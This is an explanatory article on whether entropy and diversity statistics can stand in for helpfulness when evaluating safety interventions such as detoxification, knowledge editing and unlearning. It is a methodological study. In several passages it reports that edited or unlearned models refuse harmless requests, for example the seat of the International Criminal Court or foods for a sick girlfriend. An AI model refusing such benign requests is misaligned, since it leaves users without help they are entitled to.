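# Are output entropy and diversity valid proxies for helpfulness in safety evaluations?

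## What do entropy and diversity statistics measure, and what is helpfulness?

Output entropy measures how unpredictable a language model's text is, and output diversity measures how varied it is. Both come from research on chatbots and text generation, where models tended to repeat themselves or give everyone the same dull reply. In AI safety, researchers who change a model to produce less harmful text must show that it still does its ordinary work. Measuring that directly takes human raters, tests with known answers, or a second language model acting as judge, while counting repeated words takes only a few lines of code. Some studies therefore report an entropy or diversity score as a proxy for usefulness. Several of these scores share a name but measure different things, which causes much of the confusion about them.

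### From prompt to text

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of a word. Given a prompt, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write it with a temperature *t* that sharpens or flattens the result:

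$$p(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/t)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/t)}$$

Here $u_i$ is the logit of token *i*. If only two tokens were possible, with logits 2 and 1, they would get probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 at temperature 1, and 0.88 and 0.12 at temperature 0.5. A decoding procedure then selects one token and appends it to the text, and the network computes a new set of probabilities for the longer text. The loop runs until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $q$ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

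$$p(y \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

where *t* now counts the steps and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response already written.

The decoding procedure affects the text a model produces without changing the model itself. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and beam search tracks several partial texts to find a continuation with a high overall probability. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Top-k sampling restricts the draw to the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling restricts it to the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. The same model can produce repetitive text under beam search and rambling text under unrestricted sampling. A study that compares a model's text before and after a change must therefore use the same decoding procedure for both, because a difference in decoding could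 otherwise account for the difference in text.

A safety intervention can act at several points in this process. Unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour, changes the network's weights. Its simplest form, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training so that the model gives a lower probability to the text it should forget. Other training teaches the model to refuse certain questions. Knowledge editing rewrites single facts. Some methods do this by changing weights, and others by replacing the network's internal representation of a person or place. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and shifts the network's intermediate values while it runs. A decoding intervention adjusts the probabilities just before a token is selected.

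All of these ultimately change next-token probabilities, and they usually do so for more than the harmful prompts. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) explain why this happens in unlearning. The questions a model should forget resemble ones it should still answer, so training that makes answers to the former less likely easily does the same to answers to the latter. A measure of usefulness has to detect this side effect.

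### Statistics of the model's predictions

Predictive entropy describes how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TokenBuncher*, a paper on protecting models from harmful retraining, define it for a context *c* (the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far) and a vocabulary *V*:

$$H(Y \mid c) = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid c)\,\log p(v \mid c)$$

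Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A model that puts all its probability on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and four equally likely tokens give 2 bits. The maximum for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens is about 15 bits, reached when all tokens are equally likely. Averaging the entropy over the steps of a response gives a single number. In the two-token example above, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the entropy from 0.84 to 0.53 bits without changing the network.

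This formula takes the prompt as context but doesn't include the right answer. If a model completing "2 + 2 =" gives "4" a probability of 0.9 and "5" a probability of 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits. The entropy would be the same if the two probabilities were swapped.

Perplexity uses the same probabilities but looks up only the tokens that actually appear in the text:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid q) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})\Big)$$

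If every token in a response had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Many papers instead report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the cross-entropy. A low value of either means that the scoring model assigned high probabilities to the tokens. The scoring model may be the one that wrote the text or a separate reference model, and it may or may not receive the prompt, so "perplexity" can refer to different measurements in different papers. When a model scores text it sampled from its own unaltered probabilities, cross-entropy and average predictive entropy agree on average. They generally differ under greedy decoding or with a separate scorer.

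### Statistics of the finished text

The remaining scores can be computed without access to the model, by counting words or n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) in the finished text.

Distinct-n is the plainest: the number of different n-grams divided by the number of all n-grams. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, introduced it for chatbot replies, though they divided by the number of words even when counting pairs. Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, pointed out a gap in it. Take a text of 100 tokens in which A and B each occur 50 times, and another in which A occurs once and B 99 times. Both have a distinct-1 of 0.02. To tell them apart, Zhang and colleagues proposed an entropy over the counts,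 here called text entropy. If $f(w)$ is the share of the text's n-grams that are *w*, then

$$H_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{w} f(w)\,\log_2 f(w)$$

The evenly divided text scores 1 bit and the lopsided one 0.08.

Length affects both scores, in opposite directions. A text of *N* tokens can have a text entropy of at most $\log_2 N$, so longer texts can reach higher values. Distinct-n tends to fall as text accumulates, because any writer reuses "the" and "of". In the Reddit data of Zhang and colleagues, with 2,000 test prompts, the human replies had a distinct-1 of only 0.129. To remove the effect of length on text entropy, Yuan and colleagues divide it by its ceiling:

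$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{-\sum_{w} f(w)\,\log_2 f(w)}{\log_2 N}$$

The result runs from 0 to 1. It is undefined for a single-token answer, since $\log_2 1 = 0$, so a correct "Yes" has no score without an extra rule.

Two short texts show the arithmetic, with each word as one token and capitals ignored. "Car car car car" has four tokens, of which one is different, so distinct-1 is 1/4 = 0.25. The share of "car" is 1 and $\log_2 1 = 0$, so the text entropy is 0, and 0 divided by $\log_2 4 = 2$ is still 0. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has six tokens, all different. Distinct-1 is 6/6 = 1. Each word has a share of 1/6, which gives a text entropy of $\log_2 6$, or 2.58 bits, and dividing by the ceiling of $\log_2 6$ gives 1. So far the scores rank the two texts as any reader would. (Altered versions of the Canberra sentence, with a wrong city or a scrambled order, are another matter.)

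Papers on knowledge editing often report a related number under the name "fluency" or "generation entropy". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, describe it as a weighted average of the text entropies of bigrams (pairs) and trigrams (triples), and note that it drops when text is repetitive. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Knowledge Scalpel*, print the weights:

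$$\text{Fluency} = \tfrac{2}{3} H_{2} + \tfrac{4}{3} H_{3}$$

where $H_2$ and $H_3$ are the text entropies of the bigrams and trigrams. The weights add up to 2, which makes this a sum and not an average. For a text of 100 tokens the ceiling would be about 13.2 bits. Yet Liu and colleagues report 5.36 for an unedited Llama-2-7B and 6.09 for Mistral-7B on texts of up to 100 tokens, figures that fit weights of 1/3 and 2/3, whose ceiling is 6.6. Meng and colleagues report 626.6 for an unedited GPT-2 XL, which must be bits multiplied by 100, since no text is long enough to have an entropy of 626 bits. Anyone comparing "fluency" across papers has to check the scale first.

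The metric is called fluency, but its formula doesn't account for grammar or meaning. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) uses generation entropy to measure fluency and explains that a low value indicates repetitive text. *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (2025) describes fluency as a measure of excessive repetition. Short answers also score lower because the entropy isn't divided by its maximum possible value. With weights of 1/3 and 2/3, the Canberra sentence scores 2.1 bits, while an ordinary longer passage scores 5.36. Liu and colleagues find that one editing method lowers Llama-2-7B's score to 2.60, but the score alone doesn't show whether the outputs were repetitive, short, or both.

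Self-BLEU compares responses with one another. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in a set of reference texts. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, a benchmarking platform for text generators, turned it inward by scoring each generated text against all the others and taking the mean. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) writes this for a set of generated texts *S* as

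$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathrm{BLEU}(s,\, S \setminus \{s\})$$

A high score means that the texts overlap, and a lower score means that they are more varied. The score depends a good deal on the length of the n-grams. For the same conventionally trained model, Zhu and colleagues report 0.916 with n-grams of up to two words and 0.408 with n-grams of up to five.

| Statistic | What it describes | What it takes as input | Is the prompt in the formula? |
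|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | The model | The probabilities at each step of one response | Yes, as context |
| Perplexity | A text, relative to a scoring model | One response | Only if the scorer receives it |
| Text entropy, plain or normalised | A text | One response, or a pool of responses | No |
| "Fluency" | A text | One response, usually averaged over many | No |
| Distinct-n | A text | One response, or a pool of responses | No |
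| Self-BLEU | A set of texts | Two or more responses | No |

The statistics in two of the rows can be computed on one response or on a pool of responses, and papers do not always state which they used. Scoring one response measures variety inside an answer (within-response diversity), while scoring a pool measures variety among answers (across-response diversity). A chatbot that gives every user the same well-written sentence would do well on the first measure and very poorly on the second. Zhang and colleagues present their entropy as a property of a given sentence, but they report 9.57 for the human replies in their Reddit data. Sentences in that data have at most 53 words, and therefore at most 50 four-word runs, which limits the entropy of a single sentence to 5.6 bits. The reported figure must therefore have been computed over a pool.

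### Two quantities called entropy

Predictive entropy is calculated from the model's probabilities, and text entropy from the text it generates. The two often rise and fall together, because a model with many options open at each step tends to write more varied text. But they can diverge, because the variety of the text also depends on how the decoder selects from those options.

Yuan and colleagues' unlearning method trains a model to give every token in the vocabulary the same probability on the questions it should forget. This uniform distribution has the highest possible predictive entropy. When they asked such a model for memorable book titles by an invented novelist, it printed a single Cyrillic letter over and over, an output with a text entropy of zero. A network with random weights, which also predicts close to uniformly, repeated one Portuguese word in the same way. The likely reason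 is that when all probabilities are nearly equal, some token is still slightly more probable than the rest, and a decoder that always picks the most probable token can pick the same one at every step. Random sampling from the same probabilities would have produced a jumble of unrelated tokens, with a text entropy close to its maximum, and that output would have been worthless too.

Predictive entropy can also be low when text entropy is high. A model reciting the alphabet assigns a probability near 1 to each next letter, so its predictive entropy is near 0, but the text has a normalised entropy of 1 because each of the 26 letters appears once.

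Yuan and colleagues call their normalised text entropy "token entropy", but other writers use that name for predictive entropy. A claim that an intervention "preserved entropy" is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two the study computed and what decoding it used.

### Helpfulness, and what a proxy for it must do

A response is helpful to the extent that it does what the user legitimately asked for. It must be relevant to the request, correct, complete enough for the purpose, and usable, so code has to run and instructions have to be in an order someone can follow. Refusing a harmful request doesn't count as a failure of helpfulness, because the request isn't legitimate. Refusing a benign request, one with no harmful purpose, does count as a failure and is usually called over-refusal.

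Each of those parts relates the response to the request, the facts or the user's purpose, and the text statistics above have no term for any of these. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write quality as $Q(y \mid x)$, a score for a response *y* given the prompt *x*. They write diversity as $D(\mathcal{Y})$, a score for a group of responses, which does not include the prompt. Zhang and colleagues had already separated the two ideas in 2018. A chatbot that answers "I don't know", "I haven't a clue" and "I couldn't tell you" is diverse but uninformative. They also had human judges rate relevance and informativeness separately, because a reply like "Sure" may be relevant but tells the listener little.

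A statistic that ignores the prompt can still work as a proxy for helpfulness, just as a thermometer can help detect an infection without measuring it directly. The statistic must fall when helpfulness falls and stay steady when helpfulness does, across the range of changes that the study actually makes. Agreement in one extreme case is much weaker evidence, because nearly any measure of text will separate "Car car car car" from a real answer, while most studies need to compare models that all write in sentences.

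The results of Yuan and colleagues show how much those two demands can differ. They used several methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people, then asked it about other people it should still have known about. They measured correctness as the share of answers from which the reference answer follows, as judged by a separate language-inference model. Before unlearning, the model had a normalised text entropy of 0.89 and a correctness of 0.63. One version of gradient ascent badly damaged the model, lowering text entropy to 0.37 and correctness to 0.14. One version of negative preference optimisation, a gentler relative of gradient ascent, left text entropy at 0.84 but lowered correctness to 0.09. Three models that had learned to refuse scored above 0.99 on text entropy and 0 on correctness. Someone using only text entropy would have caught the first failure, missed the second, and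 ranked the three refusing models above the original. Yuan and colleagues avoided this mistake by combining text entropy with five other measures in a harmonic mean, which drops towards zero when any one of them does.

The relation between a statistic and helpfulness can also reverse from one range of scores to another. When Li and colleagues introduced distinct-n, crowdworkers compared replies from their new system with replies from older ones. The judges preferred the new system to the standard neural baseline, which had a lower distinct-1 (0.023 against 0.051), and preferred it by a wider margin to a system built on machine translation, which had a higher one (0.098). *Mirostat* (Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) cites reports that people like text whose perplexity is neither too high nor too low, and Holtzman and colleagues argue that good machine text should have a perplexity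 close to that of human text. A rise in such a score may therefore be an improvement or damage, depending on where the model started. Wang and colleagues found that diversity and quality moved in opposite directions. Among ten answers to the same prompt, the untuned Llama-3-8B gave 8.13 different ones on average and the instruction-tuned version gave 2.58, while the average quality score from a reward model rose from 1.28 to 7.62.

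A proxy's validity also depends on what it is meant to measure. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that rewrite a text to trigger chosen activations inside a model, uses cross-entropy as a proxy for fluency. To check this proxy, five people rated 80 texts from four methods, covering the full range from bad to good. Texts with lower cross-entropy tended very strongly to get higher fluency ratings (a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement). This is good evidence that cross-entropy tracks fluency in that setting, but it doesn't show whether the texts were true or answered anyone's question.

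Even for fluency, a score that detects broken text may not distinguish between two methods that both work. In Meng and colleagues' comparison of editing methods on GPT-2 XL, the worst method lowered generation entropy from 626.6 to 383.0. Their own method and a form of constrained fine-tuning scored nearly the same, at 621.9 and 621.4. But fifteen volunteers who read the texts side by side found those from the new method somewhat less fluent, and Meng and colleagues concluded that their metrics had missed a real loss of fluency.

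## How did these statistics come to stand in for helpfulness in safety studies?

Distinct-n began as a check for a fault in the neural chatbots of the mid-2010s, which answered very different messages with the same few phrases, such as "I don't know". Li and colleagues used it to show that their new system's replies were more varied, and they claimed nothing more for it. Safety researchers later adopted distinct-n and related metrics to look for side effects of their interventions. Most treated the scores as signs of varied or readable text. Some also counted them towards "general performance" or "model utility", and one group equated a high score with helpful output.

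### Diversity in detoxification

Detoxification methods try to stop a model from continuing harmless text with insults or threats. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DEXPERTS*, did this at decoding time with two extra models, an "expert" trained on non-toxic online comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. At each step, their method adds the difference between the two models' logits to the logits of the main model:

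$$\tilde{P}(X_t \mid x_{<t}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z_t + \alpha\,(z_t^{+} - z_t^{-})\big)$$

Here $z_t$, $z_t^{+}$ and $z_t^{-}$ are the logits of the main model, the expert and the anti-expert, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. A token loses probability when its anti-expert logit is much higher than its expert logit.

A detoxified model could look safe by continuing every prompt with the same bland phrase, so it made sense to check variety. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-2 10,000 harmless prompts, sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each, and computed distinct-1, distinct-2 and distinct-3 among the 25. Without steering, 52% of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. Steering with the largest expert and anti-expert models reduced this to 13%, while distinct-2 fell only from 0.85 to 0.84. They concluded that their method preserved output diversity.

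They did not present diversity as evidence of quality. They measured fluency separately, as perplexity under a larger GPT-2, and had people compare continuations for toxicity, fluency, and whether they followed from the opening. Their results show why one score could not have measured both diversity and fluency. GeDi, an earlier detoxification method in the same comparison, had the highest distinct-1 (0.62, against 0.58 for plain GPT-2) but also the worst perplexity (60, against 25).

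### "Fluency" in knowledge editing

Detoxification studies took entropy from work on knowledge editing. In a 2022 paper on rewriting single facts in GPT models, Meng and colleagues tested whether an edit damaged the model's writing in general. They used the weighted n-gram entropy described above and tied it to repetition, a narrow claim, but the score was also called "fluency". A 2015 machine-translation metric had already linked entropy to fluency, but in the opposite direction, treating lower entropy of the words that matched a reference translation as a sign of fluency.

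Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) brought the n-gram score into safety evaluation in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*. Their benchmark, SafeEdit, combines 540 harmful questions in nine categories with 48 attack prompts, which are worded to get a model to answer anyway. A classifier judges whether the edited model's replies are safe. To detect side effects, the benchmark also includes a group of measures called General Performance, which covers trivia questions, news summaries, and "Fluency". Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite Meng and colleagues for the Fluency measure.

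The trivia and summary tests use ordinary material, but SafeEdit computes Fluency on replies to malicious inputs, where the right reply is usually a refusal. A high score means that the reply, whether a refusal or a harmful answer, was not repetitive, so it is weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary requests. The score can also fall when the model behaves well, because shorter texts score lower and refusals are often shorter than harmful answers.

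Wang and colleagues then average the three numbers, although trivia accuracy and summary quality are scored out of 100 and fluency is an entropy of a few bits. Unedited Llama-2-7B-Chat scores 6.66 on fluency, 55.15 on trivia and 22.29 on summaries, for an average of 28.03. If the model repeated one word forever, its fluency would fall to zero but the average would drop by only 2.2 points, so the average barely reflects the failure that the entropy score is meant to detect.

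The separate columns are more informative, and in one case they differ sharply. Direct preference optimisation, a training method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, barely changed Mistral-7B's fluency, which went from 5.60 to 5.38, but cut its trivia score from 51.24 to 6.12. The fluency score alone would not have revealed that the model had lost nearly nine tenths of its correct answers. Wang and colleagues report related problems with their own editing method, DINM, which adjusts one layer of the network using a single example. They note that edited models often repeat sentences and that edited versions of Mistral refuse harmless questions, such as which city is the seat of the International Criminal Court.

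A year later, Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, revised the benchmark to catch this kind of over-refusal. They argued that trivia and summaries were not enough, because the requests most likely to suffer from a safety edit are everyday instructions that resemble the harmful ones. (Their example is a question about how to aim better with a slingshot.) They moved the fluency measure to safe requests and added a test called Defense Locality:

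$$\mathrm{DL} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_{W'}([S;q]),\; f_{W}([S;q])\big)\big]$$

For each harmless query *q*, preceded by a safety instruction *S*, the test compares the answer of the edited model $f_{W'}$ with the answer of the original model $f_W$. *Sim* scores how similar the two answers are in meaning, and the test averages this score over all queries.

Changing the prompts made a large difference. On malicious inputs, Llama-2-7B-Chat edited with DINM had kept 79% of its original fluency score (5.28 of 6.66). On safe requests, Lu and colleagues found that it kept only 45% (3.43 of 7.66), and its Defense Locality was 13.55 out of 100. Its trivia score barely changed, from 55.15 to 53.37. The contrast was greater on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where fluency fell from 7.89 to 1.20 and locality was 3.92, while trivia fell by less than two points. In their example from this model, it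 answered a request for foods suitable for a sick girlfriend with an apology repeated over and over.

The entropy score has in its favour that, when computed on the right prompts, it exposed a breakdown that two standard benchmarks missed. It was less sensitive to milder damage. Two other editing methods left Llama-2's fluency within about 6% of the original, yet their locality scores were only 75 and 76. Defense Locality does at least depend on what the model was asked, but it rewards agreement with the original model. An edited model therefore loses points for a different answer that is just as good, and gets full marks for repeating the original's mistakes.

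### Unlearning and the claim of helpfulness

The strongest claim for any of these statistics comes from research on unlearning. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) used gradient ascent to make models forget harmful answers, copyrighted text and false statements. They measured "diversity" as the percentage of unique tokens in the output, which is essentially distinct-1. They write that a high score indicates that the model generates "non-trivial, informative, and helpful outputs".

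They computed this score on prompts meant to trigger the unwanted behaviour, and their aims for those prompts were much lower than the sentence suggests. They assumed that developers had examples only of bad answers, so the most they could ask for was a harmless reply, and they expressly accepted nonsense strings. A high score could not have meant helpfulness under those conditions. One of their models scored far higher after unlearning with a method whose replies to harmful prompts were mostly blanks or nonsense.

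The same study also used the diversity score in a more defensible way, to check the perplexity results it reported. Perplexity can look excellent when a model repeats one character, because each repetition is easy to predict, so Yao and colleagues treated it as meaningless when diversity was extremely low. To measure usefulness on normal prompts, they used a reward model, which is a network trained to predict human preferences, and similarity to the original model's answers, rather than diversity.

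*Learn while Unlearn* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes a vaguer claim, that "information entropy" measures "expression performance". It defines the term only with the general formula for entropy, which fits both predictive entropy and text entropy. The reported values are probably text entropy, because they rise from 4.14 to 4.72 bits across three sizes of GPT-Neo, while perplexity on a broad collection of text falls from 20.1 to 12.0. Larger models are generally more certain of the next token, so predictive entropy should have fallen too.

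Tang and colleagues measured entropy alongside nine classification tasks, four dialogue tasks, perplexity, and ratings by people and by GPT-4, so their results show where these measures disagree. When they applied the unlearning method of Yao and colleagues to the largest GPT-Neo model, entropy fell from 4.72 to 1.64. Average accuracy on the classification tasks fell only from 52.4% to 50.9%, and the dialogue score stayed level. In their printed example, the model repeated a sentence about cloud computing after unlearning when given the start of a passage it was supposed to forget. The drop in entropy reflected a real fault in the model's writing, but the model largely kept its ability to do the other tasks.

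Two later groups adopted token entropy, the normalised score that Yuan and colleagues had brought into unlearning research. *R-TOFU* (Yoon, Jeung and No, 2025) studies reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The models first learn facts about 200 invented authors and then have to forget some of them. Yoon and colleagues treat lower token entropy as a sign of more repetition and poorer output quality. They include it in Model Utility, a harmonic mean that also covers word overlap with the right answer, similarity to the model's earlier output, and whether the output implies the right answer. They leave it out of their forgetting score because, they say, no correct answer exists after unlearning. This reason is puzzling, since token entropy can be calculated without a correct answer.

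In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe higher token entropy as a mark of "more diverse and readable generations" and include it in both Model Utility and Forget Efficacy, their score for forgetting. Including it in Forget Efficacy penalises models that forget by breaking down. Suppose a model reveals nothing and scores a perfect 1 on the other four parts of Forget Efficacy, but has a token entropy of 0.01 because it repeats a single word. Its Forget Efficacy is the harmonic mean of the five scores, 5 / (4 + 100), or about 0.05.

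The harmonic mean also limits how much an inflated entropy score can raise Model Utility. If the other five parts are all 0.6, raising token entropy from 0.9 to a perfect 1 lifts the result only from 0.635 to 0.643. If any of the other parts is zero, so is the result. In tests by Zare Zade and colleagues, four methods that train a model to give answers like "I don't know" scored a Model Utility of exactly 0 when the model had to forget 5% of the authors. Token entropy alone would probably not have detected this, just as it did not detect the refusing models in the study by Yuan and colleagues.

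### Readable or helpful?

The table sets out what each group computed and what they took a high score to mean.

| Study | Score | Text scored | What a high score means to the authors | Where it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, on chatbots | Distinct-n | Chatbot replies | Varied replies | Diversity |
| Liu and colleagues, on DExperts | Distinct-n | 25 continuations of each harmless opening | Varied output | Diversity |
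| Meng and colleagues, on editing facts | N-gram entropy | Text by the edited model | Little repetition | Fluency |
| Wang and colleagues, on SafeEdit | N-gram entropy | Replies to malicious inputs | Fluent replies | General performance |
| Lu and colleagues | N-gram entropy | Replies to safe requests | Fluent replies | General performance |
| Yao and colleagues | Share of unique tokens | Replies to prompts that trigger the unwanted behaviour | Informative and helpful output | Performance on unlearned material |
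| Tang and colleagues | "Information entropy" | Text by the unlearned model | Good "expression performance" | Original capabilities |
| Yoon and colleagues | Token entropy | Answers about retained and general knowledge | Less repetition, better quality | Model utility |
| Zare Zade and colleagues | Token entropy | Answers about retained, general and forgotten knowledge | Diverse, readable text | Model utility and forgetting |

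Most of these groups claim only that the text is varied, free of loops or readable. If so, people should find the low-scoring outputs harder to read, which is easy to test. Showing that the model is helpful would take much more evidence, and only Yao and colleagues claim this outright. But the last column shows that measures of repetition are also counted towards "general performance" or "model utility", and a reader who sees only the heading or the average can easily take it for a measure of usefulness.

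The same thing can happen with the word "coherence". 2026 papers on activation steering use it for n-gram repetition and for the compression ratio, which reflects how much a file-compression program can shrink a text; repetitive text shrinks more. But coherence ordinarily means that sentences follow from one another, and shuffling the sentences of a good answer would barely change either number.

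### Why researchers use them

The plainest reason is that these statistics take far less work than human evaluation. In the DExperts study, people compared continuations for 120 openings, which took 960 comparisons with three raters each, or 2,880 sets of judgements. Distinct-n covered 250,000 continuations for most of the systems, with no raters. A model judge is cheaper than human raters, but Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, a review of more than 180 papers, that both often work as black boxes and may be biased. A count of repeated words has neither problem, and anyone can reproduce it exactly.

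The survey also gives some idea of how common such scores are. In its section on testing what a model still remembers, Qiu and colleagues list a repetition measure called Rep3 among several "less prevalent" metrics. They cite two papers for the whole group, compared with more than 40 for ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Because that section concerns memory, it is only indirect evidence about usefulness, but it suggests that repetition scores were a secondary measure in unlearning research rather than the standard test.

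These scores are especially appealing in unlearning research, too, because better comparisons are hard to make. Ideally, researchers would compare the unlearned model with one retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, but for large models that is far too expensive. There is also usually no single right reply to a question about something the model should have forgotten. Entropy and diversity scores need no reference answer, so they are among the few measures researchers can still compute, and they do detect the repetitive loops that careless unlearning produces.

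That justification applies only to the forgotten material, since researchers can test the answers to benign prompts directly.

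## What did research on text degeneration show?

The repetition scores in these safety studies go back to a problem that became prominent around 2019, when language models had become fluent enough to write whole paragraphs. Their sentences were usually good, but longer texts often broke down into loops or incoherence, which researchers call degeneration. Experiments on degeneration are good evidence of how entropy and diversity relate to text quality. Quality improves as text becomes less repetitive, up to a point, then gets worse.

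### Loops at one end, nonsense at the other

Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of web documents. They generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens and compared the output of different decoding procedures with human text.

Greedy decoding and beam search both produced loops of repeated text. Both methods aim for the most probable continuation, on the reasoning that a good model should give good text a high probability. When the prompt was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search began a sentence about a study and then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. With greedy decoding, 74% of passages ended in a loop, defined as a phrase of at least two tokens occurring three or more times in a row.

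A more thorough search would not have helped, because GPT-2 gave these loops a much higher probability per token than it gave human text. Human writing rarely stays predictable for long. Holtzman and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid stating the obvious.

Pure sampling, which draws each token at random from the full distribution, removed the loops but produced incoherent text. For example, it turned the unicorns into cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros". Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together have a noticeable share of the probability. If the tail has 3% of the probability at every step, a 200-token passage will contain six tail tokens on average and have only a 0.2% chance of containing none. Each tail token also becomes part of the context for later predictions, so one odd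 word can make the rest of the passage less coherent.

Nucleus sampling, their solution, cuts off the tail by keeping only the most probable tokens, as many as are needed for their combined probability to reach a threshold *p*. It then rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05 and the threshold is 0.9, the first two add up to only 0.85, so the third is also kept. The rescaled probabilities are 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11, and the fourth token can't occur. The set shrinks to one token when that token's probability alone reaches the threshold, and it can grow to about a thousand when many words would fit. Top-k sampling, by contrast, always keeps the same number of tokens.

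The table gives their main results, with perplexity calculated by GPT-2 Large itself.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Self-BLEU | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 12.38 | 0.31 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 0.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 0.44 | 28.94% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 0.44 | 8.86% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.35 | 0.66% |
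| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.32 | 0.36% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.32 | 0.28% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.28 | 0.22% |

Lower self-BLEU means more variety, so a ranking by diversity would put pure sampling first, ahead of the human writers. Pure sampling also produced slightly fewer loops than the humans. Yet Holtzman and colleagues found its text harder to understand than that of any other sampling method. They judged each method by how close its output came to human text, and nucleus sampling came closest in perplexity.

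### Why models loop

Holtzman and colleagues found that a model becomes more likely to repeat a phrase each time the phrase occurs, which creates a self-reinforcing loop. This held for nearly every phrase they tried, including randomly sampled ones. The effect also appears in newer models. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), a study of models shrunk by deleting weights, reports that the probabilities of the repeated tokens quickly level off once a loop has formed.

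This explains why a model stays in a loop, but not why it enters one. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) attribute repetition to the training objective, which favors giving the correct next token a high probability but treats wrong repeats like any other error. They gave a 16-layer model passages of human text and looked at its most probable next token. That token had already appeared in the previous 128 words in 62% of cases, compared with 49% for the token that actually came next. Because the context was human text, the bias was present before the model had written anything. When the model wrote continuations with greedy decoding, 43% of their n-grams were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human continuations.

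To correct the bias, Welleck and colleagues added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathcal{L}^t = -\alpha \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}^t} \log\big(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\big) - \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The last term is the ordinary objective, where $x_t$ is the correct next token. The sum is a penalty that grows as the model gives more probability to the tokens in $\mathcal{C}^t$, which are those already in the text other than $x_t$. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Human evaluators preferred beam-search text from the retrained model to nucleus-sampled text from the ordinary one, which suggests that decoding was not the only cause of the degeneration.

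In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to repetition in the training data. They sorted each of five datasets by how repetitive its texts were, split it into six parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. More repetitive training data led to more repetitive output, and the models amplified the repetition more than tenfold. Loops became much rarer when the researchers hid repeated words from the model's attention during training. They argue that earlier remedies, including Welleck and colleagues', worked because they also penalised repetition in the training data.

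Other researchers look for the cause in the trained network, especially in circuits that copy earlier text. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes the choice between this explanation and the data-based one as still open. Experiments on training data require researchers to train their own models, so they cover only a few similarly built models.

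### Where readers find the best text

Holtzman and colleagues took human text as their standard. Two studies from 2020 asked readers directly how quality changes as text becomes more predictable.

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 continuations by a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters. They compared the ratings with the log probability the model gave each continuation, which is negative and closer to zero for more probable text. Ratings rose with log probability up to about −58 and then fell, a decline the researchers call the "likelihood trap". For one opening about a company's phone menu, a nonsensical continuation had a log probability of −229, a reasonable one −86, and one that repeated the opening −23. Fewer than 0.5% of randomly sampled texts fell into the trap, so it mainly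 affects decoding methods that select for probable text.

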